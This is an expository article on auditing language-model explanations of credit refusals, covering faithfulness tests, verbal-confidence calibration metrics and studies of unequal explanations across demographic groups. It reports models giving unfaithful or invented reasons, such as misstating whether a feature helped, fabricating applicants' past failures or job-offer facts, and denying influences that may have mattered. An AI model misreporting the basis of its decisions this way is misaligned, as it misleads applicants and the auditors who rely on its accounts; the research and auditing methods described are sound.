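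The method counts a detail as stated even when the explanation dismisses it, as when Grok 4.1 Fast described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". An audit of letters should count these denials separately, because if such a detail did change the decision, the denial would be false, which is worse than an omission.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) automates a broader search for the causes of any unexpected behaviour. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. When the agent renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently misled the model. Each investigation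 cost about one to two dollars, so a bank could afford to investigate many puzzling refusals.

### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Every explanation leaves something out, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have confused incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. In their tests of three small models, at least 80 percent of the explanations omitted a hint that had changed the answer. But when they replaced some of these explanations with three dots, the answer often changed again, in up to 60 percent of cases in one setting. The written reasoning had therefore affected the answer, even though it did not mention the hint.

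They also sampled many explanations for each question. If $c$ of $n$ explanations mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen explanations does so is:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 16 explanations and a professor's opinion as the hint, this figure reached nearly 0.9 for one model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. Extra explanations made little difference when the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting or in labels.

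This defence does not help an applicant much. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13 percent of its explanations would have about a 0.9 chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but the applicant gets only one letter. Leaving out a minor influence is reasonable, but a letter that omits the detail that reversed the decision fails to give a principal reason, whatever we call the fault.

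### Whether self-explanations predict behaviour

Explanations with gaps may still be useful. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, a reader should be able to predict its decisions in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Five other language models saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

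$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much of the predictors' error an explanation removes. If the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, an NSG of 30 percent. NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent across the 18 models, so every model's explanations helped. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because the models did not always answer the same case in the same way.

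But about 6 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices sacrificed the men, which readers could not have predicted from the stated principle.

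The study also gave the predictors explanations written by a different model that had reached the same answer. These provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so the size of the gain does not measure models' self-knowledge. A model's own explanations had an advantage of only 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG, though this was statistically significant in all five model families.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the same self-knowledge in another way and found no sign of it. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a change to the prompt would change their own behaviour or each other's, using the same kind of data for both tasks. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This does not refute the earlier result, because these models were much smaller and answered yes-or-no questions instead of writing explanations.

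They also trained models to write explanations, which helped weak predictors but misled strong ones because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that a language model acting as the predictor can predict without using the explanation, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence of the explanation's quality. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested people as well as language models, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes its findings as positive.

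An auditor with access to the bank's model can test a stated reason directly instead of relying on such predictions. If a letter gives the 48-month term as the reason for refusal, the auditor can shorten the term and see whether the decision changes. The auditor can still use self-explanations to choose which details to change first.

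## Comparing confident wording with accuracy

To measure overconfidence in an explanation, the auditor splits the text into separate claims, assigns each claim a probability based on how confident its wording is, checks which claims are correct, and compares the probabilities with the results.

Suppose the applicant who asked for a 48-month loan receives a letter containing these four invented sentences. The probabilities are illustrative.

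| Sentence | Probability the wording conveys | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "The 48-month term raised our estimate of the risk." | 95% | Correct, because the SHAP value is positive |
| "Your credit history probably counted against you." | 70% | Wrong, because the SHAP value is negative |
| "A shorter term might improve your chances." | 45% | Rerun the credit model with a shorter term |
| "You would certainly have defaulted." | 100% | Compare with the credit model's estimate of 70% |

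The auditor has to first separate the claims, because a hedge usually weakens only one of them. For example, the "might" in the third sentence does not make the first sentence less certain. The last sentence needs a different check, since the bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

For a self-explanation, the auditor can check a stated reason by changing the application and resubmitting it.

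### Counting hedges

A quicker method skips the probabilities and counts hedges. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* uses a formula called the Hedging Density Score (HDS):

$$\text{HDS}(e) = \frac{\sum_{h} w_h \cdot \text{count}(h, e)}{|e|}$$

Here $|e|$ is the number of words in explanation $e$, and $w_h$ is the weight of hedge $h$. Words such as "unclear" and "debatable" have a weight of 3, "might" and "perhaps" have 2, and "typically" and "often" have 1. If a 100-word explanation contains "unclear" once, "might" twice and "typically" once, its score is (3 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.08.

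The list of hedges causes problems in refusal letters. It gives "insufficient" the top weight of 3, presumably because of phrases like "insufficient evidence". But "You have insufficient income" is a flat assertion. A 100-word letter that used the word this way three times would score 0.09 and appear more cautious than the explanation above. "We could not verify your address" also counts as hedged, because it contains "could".

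The list also leaves out "probably" and "likely", so "You would probably default" scores zero, the same as "You would certainly default". An auditor should adapt the list to the bank's letters and read a sample of the matches before using the score, for example to compare letters to different groups.

A letter with no hedges is fine if the evidence establishes all its claims, so even a perfect count of hedges would not show whether a letter is overconfident.

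### Turning phrases into probabilities

Psychologists have long asked people what probability words such as "likely" mean to them. Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 of these studies in 1990. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested whether 19 language models interpret 11 such expressions as people do. The models ranged from Llama3-8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each gave ten answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, for every expression.

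On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other expressions higher probabilities than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent among the models and 37 percent among people. Some people read this word as close to zero and others as close to 50 percent.

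The upward shift was about 2.1 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but this difference was borderline significant and disappeared when the models also had to explain their answers. If models use these words the way they interpret them, a reader who sees "unlikely" will tend to assume a lower probability than the model assigns to it.

Asking for an explanation made most models' numbers more consistent across runs, but it did not remove the upward shift, and it increased the differences between models. A plausible reason is that writing an explanation commits a model to one interpretation of a word without giving it new information about how people use that word.

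Explaining also introduced new mistakes. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes misread the scale and in one run gave "impossible" a 90 percent chance. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a 1 percent chance because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. An auditor who uses a language model to convert phrases into numbers should compare the results with how people interpret the same phrases, since a model may answer consistently and still be wrong.

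Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four models missed by more than 25 points, the average error they would have had by always answering 50.

The auditor should convert each phrase to a probability without rewording it first. In the human studies, the average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 percent instead of 100. "You are unlikely to repay" therefore conveys a risk of default 15 points higher than "You are likely to default", although the two sentences seem to mean the same thing.

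A single number also doesn't show how vague a phrase is. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked people for the lowest and highest probability that each of 80 expressions could convey, in each of seven languages. The English ranges ran from 39 to 61 percent on average. An auditor can repeat the calculations with both ends of each range. If the conclusion changes, the wording is too vague to support it.

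Speakers of different languages also interpreted the expressions differently. For example, Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to confident expressions than speakers of the other languages did. A bank that writes to customers in several languages needs a separate conversion table for each language.

Terranova and colleagues extended such a table to new expressions by looking up the most similar expressions that people had already rated. These estimates were off by 7.5 points on average, compared with 18.3 for a language model they had trained for the task.

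Many sentences contain no hedge, but the auditor still has to assign them a confidence level. Plain statements sound confident, so it makes sense to try both 90 and 100 percent and see whether the result changes.

### Calibration error and AUC

Once every explanation has a probability and a verdict, the auditor can calculate the expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts the explanations into groups with similar verbal confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

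$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ explanations are in group $b$, $\text{conf}_b$ is their average verbal confidence, and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that are correct. Suppose the wording of 60 explanations conveys 95 percent confidence and the wording of 40 conveys 70 percent, and that 70 percent of each group are correct. The first group has a gap of 0.25 and the second has none:

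$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.15$$

The other common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows whether wording helps to tell correct explanations from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random correct explanation sounds surer than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. In this example, the confident group has 42 correct explanations and 18 wrong ones, and the less confident group has 28 and 12. That makes 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a correct and a wrong explanation. The correct one sounds surer in 42 × 12 = 504 pairs, the wrong one in 28 × 18 = 504, and the other 1,092 are ties:

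$$\text{AUC} = \frac{504 + 1{,}092/2}{2{,}100} = 0.5$$

This is no better than chance, so the applicant would learn nothing from the difference in wording.

Explanations can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If the bank reworded all 100 explanations to convey 70 percent confidence, the calibration error would fall to zero but the AUC would stay at 0.5. If instead the 70 correct explanations conveyed 95 percent confidence and the 30 wrong ones 90 percent, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but the wrong explanations would still convey far too much confidence.

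In that last case, the calibration error would be 0.305 if the auditor treated 90 and 95 percent as separate groups, but 0.235 if the auditor put everything from 90 to 100 percent in one group. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score because it needs no groups. It is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The original 100 explanations would score 0.2475, and the versions that all conveyed 70 percent would score 0.21.

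The auditor should also report average confidence minus accuracy, because the calibration error does not show whether the wording is too confident or too cautious. In the original example this is 0.85 − 0.70 = +0.15, where the plus sign indicates overconfidence. With 60 explanations at 95 percent confidence and 40 at 70 percent, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average calibration error of about 0.04 by chance.

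### How well wording matches accuracy

The most direct recent test of whether models hedge without being asked to looked at answers rather than explanations. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, both in full and without a detail needed to identify the subject. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate rose from 39.1 to 52.0 percent, but they did not hedge their wrong answers significantly more often than they had with the full questions.

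Across both versions, 75.3 percent of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, at 64.0 percent compared with 40.2 percent. But the models hedged too rarely for hedges to help much in spotting errors, and the AUC was only 0.56.

These rates may depend on how Sadi and colleagues ran the test. They instructed the models to answer concisely, which may have reduced hedging. Their two raters at first agreed only moderately on which answers were hedged, then agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring again. Other raters might have classified some answers differently.

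Studies of the strongest models more often have the model state its confidence as a percentage. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol was about 98 percent confident in its answers and right about 82 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

A model can also be badly calibrated and still rank its answers fairly well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to settle. Lowering all its estimates could improve calibration without changing their order.

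Training a model to reason before it answers may make its stated confidence percentages better match its accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being correct averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models.

An auditor cannot assume that a model whose confidence percentages are accurate also writes well-calibrated letters. Terranova and colleagues found that percentages were less well calibrated than wording on multiple-choice questions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated unless researchers prompted or trained the models to express uncertainty.

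### How well wording matches internal confidence

A model's internal confidence in a claim is how strongly its probabilities, or its answers over repeated runs, favour that claim. A model can word a false claim confidently and also have high internal confidence in it. Comparing the wording with the internal confidence helps to show whether the problem is in how the model chooses its words or in what it has learned.

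Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied hedges and strengtheners, focusing mainly on the wording itself. Yona and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to compare wording with a model's internal confidence, but tested it only on commercial models and two sets of short questions. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to 16 models and ten datasets.

They used a language model to split each response into claims and score how decisive each one sounded, from 0 to 1. They then generated 20 more responses to the same question and measured how far these supported each claim. The score for a response with $N$ claims is:

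$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Here $\text{dec}(A_n)$ is how decisive claim $A_n$ sounds and $\text{conf}(A_n)$ is the model's internal confidence in it. Suppose a letter states two reasons without hedging, so each has a decisiveness of 1. If the repeated letters support one reason 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, the score is 1 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7.

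Liu and colleagues averaged these scores so that every level of internal confidence counted equally. On this scale, a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often sounded almost fully decisive even when their internal confidence was low. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62.

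Scoring decisiveness is a weak point in this method. Liu and colleagues' scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.67 on short answers. Yona and colleagues' scoring method reached only 0.21 on the same test, so its results may be a poor guide to how readers would interpret the wording.

Comparing a model's wording with how people interpret it could be unfair to a model that uses "perhaps" unusually but consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence across the sentences where it used that hedge, then used the average to predict its internal confidence when it used the hedge again.

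For GPT-5, these predictions were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order across datasets, largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether a model hedged was therefore more informative than which hedge it used. An auditor who wants to know how often statements with "probably" are correct in a bank's letters has to measure this in those letters.

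The result also depends on how the auditor estimates internal confidence. In Gani, Meskin and colleagues' *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the decisiveness of a model's written reasoning correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on word probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence based on repeated sampling.

An auditor without access to word probabilities has to estimate a model's confidence by sampling repeatedly at a temperature above zero. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that at temperature zero this method makes a model appear completely certain of every answer.

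### Confidence in the answer and in the explanation

A model can consistently reach the same decision but give different reasons for it. Suppose the bank's model makes the loan decision itself, and the auditor runs the same application 20 times. The model refuses the loan every time, but gives the length of the loan as the main reason in 11 letters (55 percent) and the account balance in the other 9. A letter that stated the main reason as confidently as the refusal would be overconfident about the reason.

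In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) asked three early GPT models to solve mathematics and common-sense problems, explain their answers, and state how confident they were in the explanations themselves. The stated confidence averaged 94.46 percent and varied too little to help a reader decide which explanations to trust.

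They also measured how consistent the explanations were when they reworded the question or ran it again. To compare two step-by-step explanations, they counted the steps in each that had a match in the other:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{m_a + m_b}{N_a + N_b}$$

Here $N_a$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of steps in the two explanations, and $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the numbers of those steps with a match in the other explanation. If two of the three steps in one explanation have a match, and both steps in the other do, the agreement is 4/5 = 0.8.

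Explanations of correct answers agreed with each other more than explanations of wrong answers did. Agreement also tended to be higher where explanations were more faithful, but for the step-by-step explanations this comparison used averages for five datasets, and the pattern held in only four of them. Agreement is therefore a better guide than a model's stated confidence, though it does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

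A letter explaining a loan's estimated risk can state without hedging what the SHAP table shows, for example, that the length of the loan raised the estimate. Claims that go beyond the table need weaker wording.

### Hedging on everything

Hedging every sentence to avoid overconfidence is misleading too. A bank might write, "It appears that the length of the loan may have played some part in our decision," when it knows from the SHAP value that the length mattered. Such wording is also hard to reconcile with the US rule that lenders give specific reasons, since an applicant cannot tell whether the length of the loan was one.

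The same measures detect overly cautious wording. If 100 explanations all convey 60 percent confidence and 95 are correct, the calibration error is 0.35. Average confidence minus accuracy is −0.35, and the minus sign shows that the wording is too cautious. The AUC is 0.5, as it would be if every explanation sounded certain.

Gani and colleagues found that some training can make a model sound more cautious without making it less confident internally. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that other researchers had trained on long examples of mathematical and scientific reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the trained version's wording was less decisive (0.46, compared with 0.80 for the original), while two measures of its internal confidence were slightly higher. Its reasoning contained more hesitation and self-correction, which a reader could easily mistake for real doubt. These results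 concern the reasoning before the answer, so an auditor would still have to check whether finished letters show the same pattern.

Stated percentages can be too low as well. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question they tested, although it tied for the best Brier score among 15 models. Some questions were about facts the models could not have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models often gave their answers a 25 percent chance of being right, the same as a blind guess among four options, but were right much more often.

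An auditor can detect indiscriminate hedging by counting hedges in correct and wrong claims separately. In Sadi and colleagues' test, the models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their correct ones. If a bank told its model to be more careful and both rates rose by 30 points, its letters would sound more modest, but the gap would still be 13.6 points.

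## Testing whether people in different groups get different explanations

An auditor can test for unequal treatment by measuring letters written to two groups of people and looking for a consistent difference. Two 2026 studies did this for decisions about loans, jobs and other matters. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked explanation narratives against SHAP values and traced most of the differences they found to a cause. Veldanda's *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* measured eight properties of self-contained explanations, but its main result would have appeared even if the models had treated every group alike.

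### Disclosing, withholding and swapping an attribute

Van den Bulck and colleagues used four datasets, covering German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law students. They trained a statistical model on each one without its protected attributes, such as sex, race or age (the law or the auditor forbids unequal treatment based on these). They then took 100 people from each dataset whom the model had judged unfavourably. The loan applicants were refused credit. The other decisions were hypothetical: no promotion for employees likely to leave, remedial classes for students likely to fail, and no law school place for applicants likely to fail the bar exam.

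Five language models wrote the narratives: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 14B. Each prompt contained the person's details, the typical values among accepted people and the three features with the largest SHAP values. It also included a 250-word limit and a statement that the statistical model had not used the protected attributes.

Each prompt came in three versions, which allowed five comparisons. One version disclosed the person's true attributes, one withheld them, and one swapped a single attribute, for example by describing a woman as a man, while every other detail stayed the same.

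| Comparison | Narratives compared | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Women and men, sex disclosed | The groups get different narratives, for whatever reason |
| Indirect | Women and men, sex withheld | Other details in their profiles are responsible |
| Disclosure | The same women, sex disclosed and withheld | Mentioning sex in the prompt changes the narrative |
| Direct | The same women, described as women and as men | The stated sex changes the narrative |
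| Value | Women described as men, and actual men | Other details matter even when the stated sex is the same |

An auditor cannot work out what to fix from the total comparison alone. If women get worse letters and describing them as men removes the gap, the language model is reacting to their sex. If the gap remains, the model is reacting to something else that differs between the women's and men's applications.

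### Scoring values, signs and ranks

The researchers scored faithfulness in three ways. Value accuracy is the share of stated feature values that are correct, such as "48 months". Sign accuracy is the share of the top three features whose direction the narrative gets right, and rank accuracy is the share that it puts in the right place. All three use the same formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct statements}}{n - \text{features with no statement}}$$

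Here $n$ is the number of features scored. If a letter gives the direction of all three top features and gets one wrong, its sign accuracy is 67 percent. If it swaps the first and second features, its rank accuracy is 33 percent, because two of the three are out of place. A feature the letter never mentions does not lower the score, so the researchers counted omissions separately.

A sixth language model, Grok 4.20, extracted the statements from each narrative without seeing the correct answers. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. They also rechecked the extractions behind every significant difference between groups.

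| Model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | $7.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | $4.00 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | $0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | $0.30 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | $0.10 |

The study found 59 significant differences: 19 in faithfulness, 34 in what the narratives mentioned and 6 in tone. GPT-4o-mini accounted for 11 of the 19 faithfulness differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 accounted for none, because they made too few errors for a gap to show.

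### Errors that reach some groups more often

In the Saudi data, having one to five years' work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o-mini said it counted against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment". It gave this plausible but false explanation to both men and women, but women received it more often because 53 percent of them had one to five years' experience, compared with 26 percent of men. GPT-4o-mini correctly stated whether the most important feature counted for or against the employee for 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men.

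The same error affected younger employees. The direction was right for 34 percent of employees aged 21 to 30. When the swapped prompts described them as older, it was right for 32 percent, compared with 68 percent for employees who really were older, so the model was reacting to their experience rather than their stated age.

GPT-4o-mini also tended to name the checking account as the main reason for refusing a loan, regardless of the SHAP values. The account was actually the main factor for 57 percent of the men but only 38 percent of the women. As a result, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified the main factor for 90 percent of the men and 65 percent of the women.

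Other errors seem to come from the need to justify the decision. For a third of the school students, all three top features pointed towards passing, so the prompt gave the model no important reason for remedial classes. Mistral Large and Ministral often invented one. They told students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". An association learned in pre-training is an unlikely cause, because a clean record does not sound like a weakness. All three top features pointed towards passing for 44 percent of students in poorer health and 25 percent of healthier students. Even when the prompt left out health, Mistral Large's sign accuracy was 83 percent for students in poorer health and 92 percent for healthier students.

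GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed the facts as well. It told employees with outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. It did this in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt disclosed the protected attributes and in 20 when the prompt withheld them. Value accuracy for women fell from 95.6 to 84.2 percent. The study does not establish why withholding information about sex, age and health would make a model misreport job offers.

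### Disclaimers that displace reasons

Differences in what the narratives mentioned came mostly from the protected attributes themselves, and half of the differences involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the best sign accuracy. In the law school data, Claude Sonnet often added a disclaimer that the applicant's "gender and race played no role in this decision". These disclaimers appeared in 38 percent of narratives for non-white applicants and 12 percent of those for white applicants. The rate was 60 percent for Hispanic applicants. When the prompt described the non-white applicants as white, their rate fell to 10 percent.

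The disclaimer is true, but it takes up part of the 250 words. The law school data had only three features outside the top three that a narrative could mention, such as an applicant's undergraduate grades. The 50 narratives for non-white applicants included 22 of the 150 possible extra facts (14.7 percent) when the prompt disclosed race and 42 (28.0 percent) when it withheld race. Disclosure therefore meant about two fewer facts for every five applicants.

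Van den Bulck and colleagues attribute this loss to the disclaimers, but the disclaimers probably explain only part of it. Narratives with a disclaimer mentioned about 0.4 fewer extra facts than those without one. Disclosing race added 15 disclaimers, which by this rough estimate would displace about 6 of the 20 missing facts. Disclosing race may also have shortened the explanations in some other way.

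Some models also cited a protected attribute as a reason for the outcome. Changing healthier students' health to "bad" in the prompt raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's narratives that mentioned health from 2 to 44 percent. In nearly half of its mentions of poor health, it presented health as affecting the outcome, although according to the prompt it had not. This is more serious than a disclaimer because it gives the student a false reason that concerns a protected attribute.

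Some differences in content are fair. The narratives mentioned undergraduate grades more often when they were above average, and women were more likely to have above-average grades. The relevant-facts standard allows a letter to mention a strength that one applicant has and another lacks. But an auditor cannot excuse a difference just because it comes from the applicants' details, since the false statements about work experience also came from those details.

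### Tone

To measure tone, the researchers counted words from a published list of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative English words:

$$S = \frac{n_{\text{pos}} - n_{\text{neg}}}{n_{\text{pos}} + n_{\text{neg}}}$$

A letter with 12 positive words and 8 negative ones scores 4/20 = 0.2. GPT-4.1's narratives averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. The gap was no longer significant when the prompt withheld the students' sex, and describing the girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36, so the stated sex caused the gap. But the effect is small. In a letter with 20 words from the list, changing one from positive to negative lowers the score by 0.1, which is more than the gap between girls and boys.

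Age had a similar effect in lending. The average score of GPT-4o-mini's narratives for older applicants fell from 0.04 to −0.03 when the prompt gave their age as 25. Ministral wrote more negatively about women's loan applications even when the prompt described the women as men, so the stated gender did not cause this difference. Women more often had a negative account balance, which Ministral tended to call "a red flag", but this explained only part of the gap.

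The word list comes from research on product reviews and suits refusal letters poorly. It counts "risk" as negative, and that word appeared 2.4 times in the average loan narrative because the model was predicting "bad credit risk". It also ignores context, so it counts "good" as positive in "Your income was not good enough". On average, every model's narratives scored as positive, although each narrative explained bad news. The list can still reveal a difference between two letters about the same case, but an auditor should read the letters before calling one of them unkind.

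### Why neither remedy is enough alone

A bank might respond by withholding protected attributes from the language model. In this study, that removed nearly all the disclaimers and the difference in tone between boys and girls. It did not remove errors triggered by other details, such as work experience, and it made GPT-4o-mini invent more values. The bank could instead buy a more faithful model. That would remove most of the false statements, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still wrote more disclaimers to non-white applicants and GPT-4.1 still wrote less positively to boys.

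The explanations showed no significant difference between groups only when the attributes were withheld and the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. Besides paying for these models, a bank that runs a small model on its own computers to protect its customers' data would have to send that data to another company.

The result also does not show that the remaining differences are negligible. With 50 people in each group and a measure that is true of about half of them, a gap must be at least about 28 percentage points for a test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Correcting for multiple tests raises that minimum.

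### How secure the 59 findings are

The study found fewer than 59 separate problems, because it counted some of them more than once. A disclaimer that mentions both gender and race counts as a mention of gender, a mention of race and a rise in the share of attributes mentioned. Fifteen of the 17 findings for Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from five comparisons of disclaimers, each counted three times.

Some of the other findings may be due to chance. Van den Bulck and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but applied it separately to many small batches of tests. The total and indirect comparisons alone account for about 200 batches. If no group differences existed, each batch would have up to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so on average up to about ten would contain one. Fourteen batches had significant results. The findings about reversed experience and disclaimers are much more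 secure than this suggests, because several comparisons support them and the researchers could see the cause in the text. For seven of the 59 findings, the researchers list the mechanism as unclear.

The study used one prompt template, ran each prompt once at temperature zero, and tested only English. It had no placebo pairs, but this matters less because the researchers kept the direction of each difference, so random changes should mostly cancel out. Still, changing an applicant's age to 25 might alter the tone just because the number is different. A placebo pair that changed the age to another one over 30 would have tested that.

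### Eight measures and 400 pairs

Veldanda used paired prompts in a simpler design. Each of 80 templates described a person and a decision in hiring, medical triage, lending or law, and asked a language model to explain the decision. The two prompts in a pair were identical except for a name or other detail that signalled the person's sex, race, age or religion, or two of these at once. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B each answered all 80 pairs, giving 400 pairs of explanations. The study had no SHAP values to check the explanations against, so it measured how they were written and not whether they were true.

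The eight measures were word count, number of distinct points, tone, hedging, reading level, variety of vocabulary, use of technical terms, and how much the explanation changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision. The table gives the average signed differences for four of them. Asterisks mark results reported as significant.

| Difference | Pairs | Words | Distinct points | Tone (−1 to 1) | Reading level (US school grades) |
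|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* | +0.01 | −0.46 |
| Racial minority minus White | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | −0.14 |
| Older minus younger | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Muslim minus Christian | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* | +0.04 | +0.58* |
| Minority on two attributes minus comparison group | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 | +0.01 | +0.26 |

Muslims received explanations with fewer points than Christians did, in slightly harder language. Women received longer explanations than men, with more points, and explanations for racial minorities were about as long as those for White people. These race and gender results do not match the paper's invented opening example, in which a White man gets detailed advice and a Black woman gets one curt sentence.

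Even the significant results are weak. The study made 25 signed tests, including those for technical terms, which hardly differed, and about one would be significant by chance. Four were significant, but their p-values appear not to be corrected for multiple testing. The p-value for the number of points in explanations to Muslims was 0.032, well above the 0.002 that a Bonferroni correction would require. Women got the longer explanation in 60 percent of 105 pairs, which is only about ten pairs more than an even split. The pairs are also not independent, because the 40 comparisons of Muslims and Christians come from eight templates, each given to five models.

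The study describes the difference in hedging between groups as large but does not report its direction, so it cannot show which groups received more cautious explanations.

### Why the main result does not show bias

That description comes from the study's main analysis. Veldanda took the absolute difference within each pair, ignoring its direction, and tested whether it was greater than zero. All eight measures passed, with p-values below $10^{-62}$. As the noise floor calculation showed, absolute differences pass this test whenever a model's output varies at all.

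The p-values themselves reveal the problem. The study used the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. With 400 differences, none of them negative or zero, the test statistic is:

$$z = \frac{n(n+1)/4}{\sqrt{n(n+1)(2n+1)/24}} = \frac{40{,}100}{2{,}313.7} \approx 17.3$$

This gives a p-value of about $1.4 \times 10^{-67}$ whatever the 400 numbers are. The smallest p-value in the study, after correction for multiple tests, is $2.7 \times 10^{-67}$, about twice that. That p-value shows only that the two explanations in a pair almost never had exactly the same score.

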